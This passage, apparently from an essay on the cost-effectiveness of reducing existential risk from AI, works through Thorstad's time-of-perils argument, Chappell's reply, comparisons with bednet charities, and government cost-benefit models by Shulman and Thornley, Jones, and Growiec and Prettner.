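If a project reduces the risk by a given proportion, its value does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk gives the project more to remove, but it also shortens the future that the project protects, and the two effects cancel out. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value, or 0.5v, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. If the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2%, but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

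Even a fraction of the lives in one century can be a large number. Suppose AI is the only existential risk and a century contains 10 billion lives, as in Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate. Spending $1 billion to remove 1% of the risk then saves 100 million lives, at $10 each. The cost per life is much higher if most of the risk comes from other sources. If the total risk is 20% per century and AI contributes only 0.1 percentage points, removing 1% of the AI risk for the same $1 billion reduces the total by only 0.005%, which saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each.

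Thorstad's result most weakens arguments that combine a tiny reduction in risk with an enormous future. It implies that reducing this century's risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of the century's value, or about a hundredth of a life. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

One way to avoid the result is to assume that later centuries will be more valuable than this one. The table shows the value of removing 10% of this century's risk under several assumptions about growth. The tenth century is worth 10 times as much as the first under linear growth, 100 times as much under quadratic growth, and 1,000 times as much under cubic growth.

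| Growth in the value of a century | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth raises the value of the work far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists. Cubic growth would also require something like a civilization that soon starts spreading through space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad notes that demographers expect the human population to shrink.

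Longer-lasting projects don't help a pessimist much either. If the risk is 20% per century, a project that cut it by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century. Cutting it by 90% forever would be worth 45 centuries.

### If the danger passes

Thorstad thinks the best way to avoid this problem is the time of perils hypothesis, which claims that existential risk is high now but will fall very low and stay there if humanity survives. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations acquire the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that those that survive this period become safe.

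Suppose there are N dangerous centuries, including this one, each with a risk of r. After that the risk falls to q per century. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is always less than one century. The second term is the chance that the project saves humanity this century, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. The next table gives the total for a project that removes a tenth of a 20% risk.

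| Dangerous centuries | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Work to reduce AI risk has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

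The formula also shows when a higher risk estimate strengthens the case for reducing risk. The expression r(1 − r)^(N − 1) is largest when r equals 1/N. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the long-term value of reducing risk rises with the risk only up to 10% per century. If the danger lasts two centuries, the value rises until the risk reaches 50% per century. If this is the only dangerous century, a higher risk always makes the work more valuable.

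Thorstad examines several reasons to expect the danger to pass and finds them weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. International unity, for example, would give governments a reason to protect everyone. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so unity would make the problem at most 20 times as important to their governments.

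The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that consumption is the source of the risk in Aschenbrenner's model. The risks that worry pessimists most come from new technology, and safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct one toward Earth. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, while pessimists generally believe that they spend far too little.

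Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with a total risk of one in six. An AI that controlled Earth could probably overpower a colony on Mars easily. *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that only a few settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future, and that some might survive by cutting off communication or giving up modern technology. This may be true of a civilization spread over many stars, but such a civilization would take a very long time to build.

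Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most for AI safety, which is that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. In a footnote, Thorstad says this raises too many questions to address in one paper. *Space settlement and the time of perils* calls the omission "a big asterisk". The argument isn't obviously right, because a system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also make a dictatorship permanent. But building the first superintelligent AI could plausibly be much more dangerous than living with it afterwards, and Thorstad's paper gives no reason to reject that possibility.

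### Whether a 1% chance is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in 2025 that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. In passages quoted in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he argued that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, unless the other 99% includes a possibility with equally large stakes on the other side, which could cancel them out.

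Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century. Removing a tenth of one century's 20% risk is then worth about 16,000 centuries. If the risk stays at 20% forever, the same reduction is worth a tenth of a century. Someone who gives the first scenario a 1% chance and the second a 99% chance should value the reduction at about 160 centuries. Almost all of that value comes from the first scenario, which they think is very unlikely.

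Thorstad argued that the hypothesis was "probably false" and concluded that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell is right that showing the hypothesis is probably false isn't enough. In the example, the safe future contributes as much expected value as the constant-risk future even if its probability is only about one in 160,000, so a critic has to argue for a probability well below that.

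In a reply published on December 26, 2025, Thorstad argued for such a low probability. The versions of the hypothesis that support the largest estimates require the risk to be around 10% to 20% this century, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10^−15.

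Thorstad also objected that anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes. In one example, the "time of carols", everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Thorstad would readily give this a probability below 10^−100. The sensible response is to argue about how plausible such scenarios are rather than invent a cheerful one to balance each bad one, because someone could always invent another bad one. Thorstad wants defenders of the time of perils hypothesis to argue for its plausibility too.

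Thorstad's other objection is that each appeal to a small probability makes the work less valuable. In the running example, with 10^14 future lives and a cost of $1 a life, AI safety is 5,000 times as cost-effective as a charity that saves a life for $5,000. If the estimate also depends on a claim with only a 1% chance of being true, AI safety is only 50 times as cost-effective. With a second such claim, its future benefits are worth half as much as the charity's. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives, AI safety would still have an advantage after six such claims, but not after a seventh.

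Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread the post, which explained how expected value works and used the 1% as an illustration for readers who already found such a figure reasonable. Chappell added that the post had allowed for scenarios that cancel each other out, and found the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. Another commenter thought the real disagreement was about whether the hypothesis deserves a very low probability. This commenter would side with Chappell if "very low" meant below about 1 in 10,000.

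A commenter on Chappell's original post raised a related problem. Giving a long, safe future a 10^−20 chance sounds overconfident, but giving it a 10% chance seems to require an almost zero risk of extinction in some distant century, which sounds overconfident too. The commenter later withdrew the objection after realizing that the risk needn't fall nearly so fast. If the risk in the Nth century is about 1/N, the chance of surviving that long is also about 1/N. The expected number of centuries is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

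The sum grows extremely slowly, though. Suppose the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 the next, 1/7 the one after, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 4/(n + 4). Over the next million centuries, this gives an expected future of about 49 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 1.2 centuries instead of 0.1. That value becomes astronomical only if later centuries are much better than this one, or if the calculation includes ever longer and less likely futures, which brings back the problem of fanaticism. So a pessimist about this century has to assume after all that the risk falls faster than 1/N, unless growth makes later centuries valuable enough to compensate.

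Chappell has shown that inconclusive evidence doesn't defeat the case for a vast future, and Thorstad that the 1% probability still needs an argument, which gets weaker each time someone uses this move. Neither has established what the probability is. For AI, it depends largely on what would happen after people safely built superintelligent systems, which neither examined in this exchange.

### Counting only people now alive

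Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today. To test this for AI, we can compare $1 billion of AI safety work with the best health charities. Earlier comparisons used $4,000 per life saved. At $5,000, which was GiveWell's estimate for bednets in 2021, $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. AI safety work that could save all 8.2 billion people alive would match this if its chance of averting extinction were:

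200,000 / 8.2 billion = about 1 in 41,000

The running example, with its chance of 1 in 100,000, saves only about 41% as many lives as the bednets. It clearly falls short, but not by much given how uncertain the inputs are. The table shows how the comparison changes with the baseline risk.

| Baseline risk | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove to match bednets | Lives saved compared with bednets if it removes 1% |
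| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1%, running example | 2.4% | 0.4 times as many |
| 0.38%, median superforecaster in 2022 | 0.64% | 1.6 times |
| 1%, rough conversion of LEAP's median to extinction | 0.24% | 4 times |
| 5%, median AI researcher in 2023 | 0.05% | 20 times |

The last column also shows how much skepticism each estimate can withstand. At a baseline risk of 1%, AI safety loses to bednets if an adjustment cuts the benefit to less than a quarter of the estimate. In the earlier calculation, a 45% chance that the work does as much harm as it would otherwise do good cut its value to a tenth. With that correction alone, AI safety would beat bednets only in the 5% row. The researchers' 5% includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so it overstates the chance that everyone dies.

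The calculation also counts every death equally. Bednets mostly save young children. If a child saved gains 60 years of life and the average person alive today has 40 left, counting years instead of lives raises the required chance from 1 in 41,000 to about 1 in 27,000.

The timing of the catastrophe could matter more. Many forecasts run to 2100, by which time most people now alive will have died of other causes. If the catastrophe came when only half of them were left, the required chance would double to about 1 in 20,000. This correction matters mainly to donors who expect dangerous AI near the end of the century rather than within ten years.

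### What governments would pay

Governments in rich countries spend far more than $5,000 to save a life. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one expected death in 2021 at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone would save 3,300 expected American lives. If it cost $1 billion, each life would cost about $300,000, which is expensive by a global health donor's standards but very cheap by the US government's.

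Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023, with later updates), apply this standard to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save about 181,500 expected American lives. Using the low value of $7 million a life, Shulman and Thornley calculate the benefit as follows:

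181,500 × $7 million / 1.07^10 = about $646 billion

The calculation assumes that the benefits arrive only after ten years and discounts them at 7% a year. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefits is worth $517 billion. The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test without counting future generations or people in other countries.

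The most important assumption, that the package reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine the many ways the world might turn out, given what we know, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If only Americans now alive are counted, the package fails the cost-benefit test when the true reduction is below about 0.077 percentage points, so a modest skeptical adjustment would overturn this version of the case.

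Shulman and Thornley think a better estimate is that the package would reduce the total risk over the decade by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. They would still be about twice the cost if a skeptic divided them by ten. But Shulman and Thornley put the total risk at about 1.85%, based on Ord's estimates, so this version of the case requires the package to remove more than a quarter of it.

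AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. To pass the test on the cautious assumptions, counting only living Americans, that money would need about a 1 in 52,000 chance of averting a catastrophe within the decade. In the running example, $10 billion has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting one, but over a century. If only a tenth of that benefit came in the next ten years, the chance would be at most 1 in 100,000 and the spending would fail. It would pass if most of the danger from AI came soon.

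Shulman and Thornley also say that a government shouldn't rely on the argument from future generations, because voters wouldn't accept the heavy taxes and deep cuts to medical care that it could justify for a minute reduction in the risk of extinction. They believe policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would still let people pay for projects that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization, if voters wanted them.

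### How robust the larger figures are

Jones's estimates of the best share of GDP to spend also count only people now alive. Jones compares the danger with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The central estimate of 15.8% of GDP assumes a 1% risk and a value of $10 million per life. It also assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it.

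A skeptical adjustment can easily overturn this result. Jones reports that if the risk were 0.1%, as in the running example, the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if the spending were one-fifth as effective.

The March 2025 version of the model also seems to make a more serious mistake by comparing the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. In the model, spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With GDP at $85,000 per person, this costs about $134,000 per person. But if a life is worth $10 million, lowering someone's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000. If we count all ten years of costs, even the first and most effective dollar buys only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero on Jones's own central assumptions.

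This doesn't show that governments should spend nothing. Jones's simpler rule gives 1.8% of GDP, and the same correction divides that by ten, to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year. The two answers differ because early spending is very effective under the simpler rule, while in the fuller model the first $1 billion removes only about 0.001% of the risk. In the running example, $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. The effectiveness of early spending matters far more than whether the baseline risk is 1% or 5%, and there is very little evidence about it.

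Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get even larger numbers by asking a different question. They calculate how much consumption a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk from AI. In one case, there is a 1% chance that an AI takeover causes extinction immediately. If it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that the AI's goals later conflict with human welfare and cause extinction after 50 years. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to eliminate these risks.

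That figure depends on several generous assumptions. The two risks add up to about 2%, and both apply only if AI takes over. Growiec and Prettner connect this case with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose estimate they report as below 0.01%. Their illustration of LeCun's view gives only a 0.5% chance that AI takes over, so a planner who shared it would pay much less in advance. The model also discounts future welfare by 0.2% to 5% a year, but it has no cutoff date after which welfare is ignored. It assumes that safe AI would make consumption grow by 5% to 40% a year indefinitely. The planner is therefore protecting an extremely rich future as well as people now alive.

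The calculation also assumes that the payment buys complete safety. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up about 25% of consumption to remove both risks. If the payment removed only 1% of each risk, the planner would give up about 0.3%. If both risks were a tenth as large and the payment still removed them entirely, the figure would be about 2.8%. Substantial spending would therefore survive a skeptical adjustment to the probabilities, but doubt about whether safety research works could remove most of it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research, but their calculation shows only how much safety would be worth, not whether more research would provide it.

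The results also depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The 10% figure uses a logarithmic utility function, which has no upper limit. With the same growth and discount rates, a planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction for the benefits of advanced AI under this function, but no more than 0.28% under one that levels off somewhat faster. Growiec and Prettner consider the second function more realistic.

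Counting present people can also favor developing AI quickly, because AI might save their lives. In slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that brings 10% annual growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People with logarithmic utility would accept a 33% risk, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even very cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, since they care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or AI. This gives a government that counts only its living citizens a reason to hesitate to slow AI down. It doesn't count against safety research that lowers the risk without delaying the cures.
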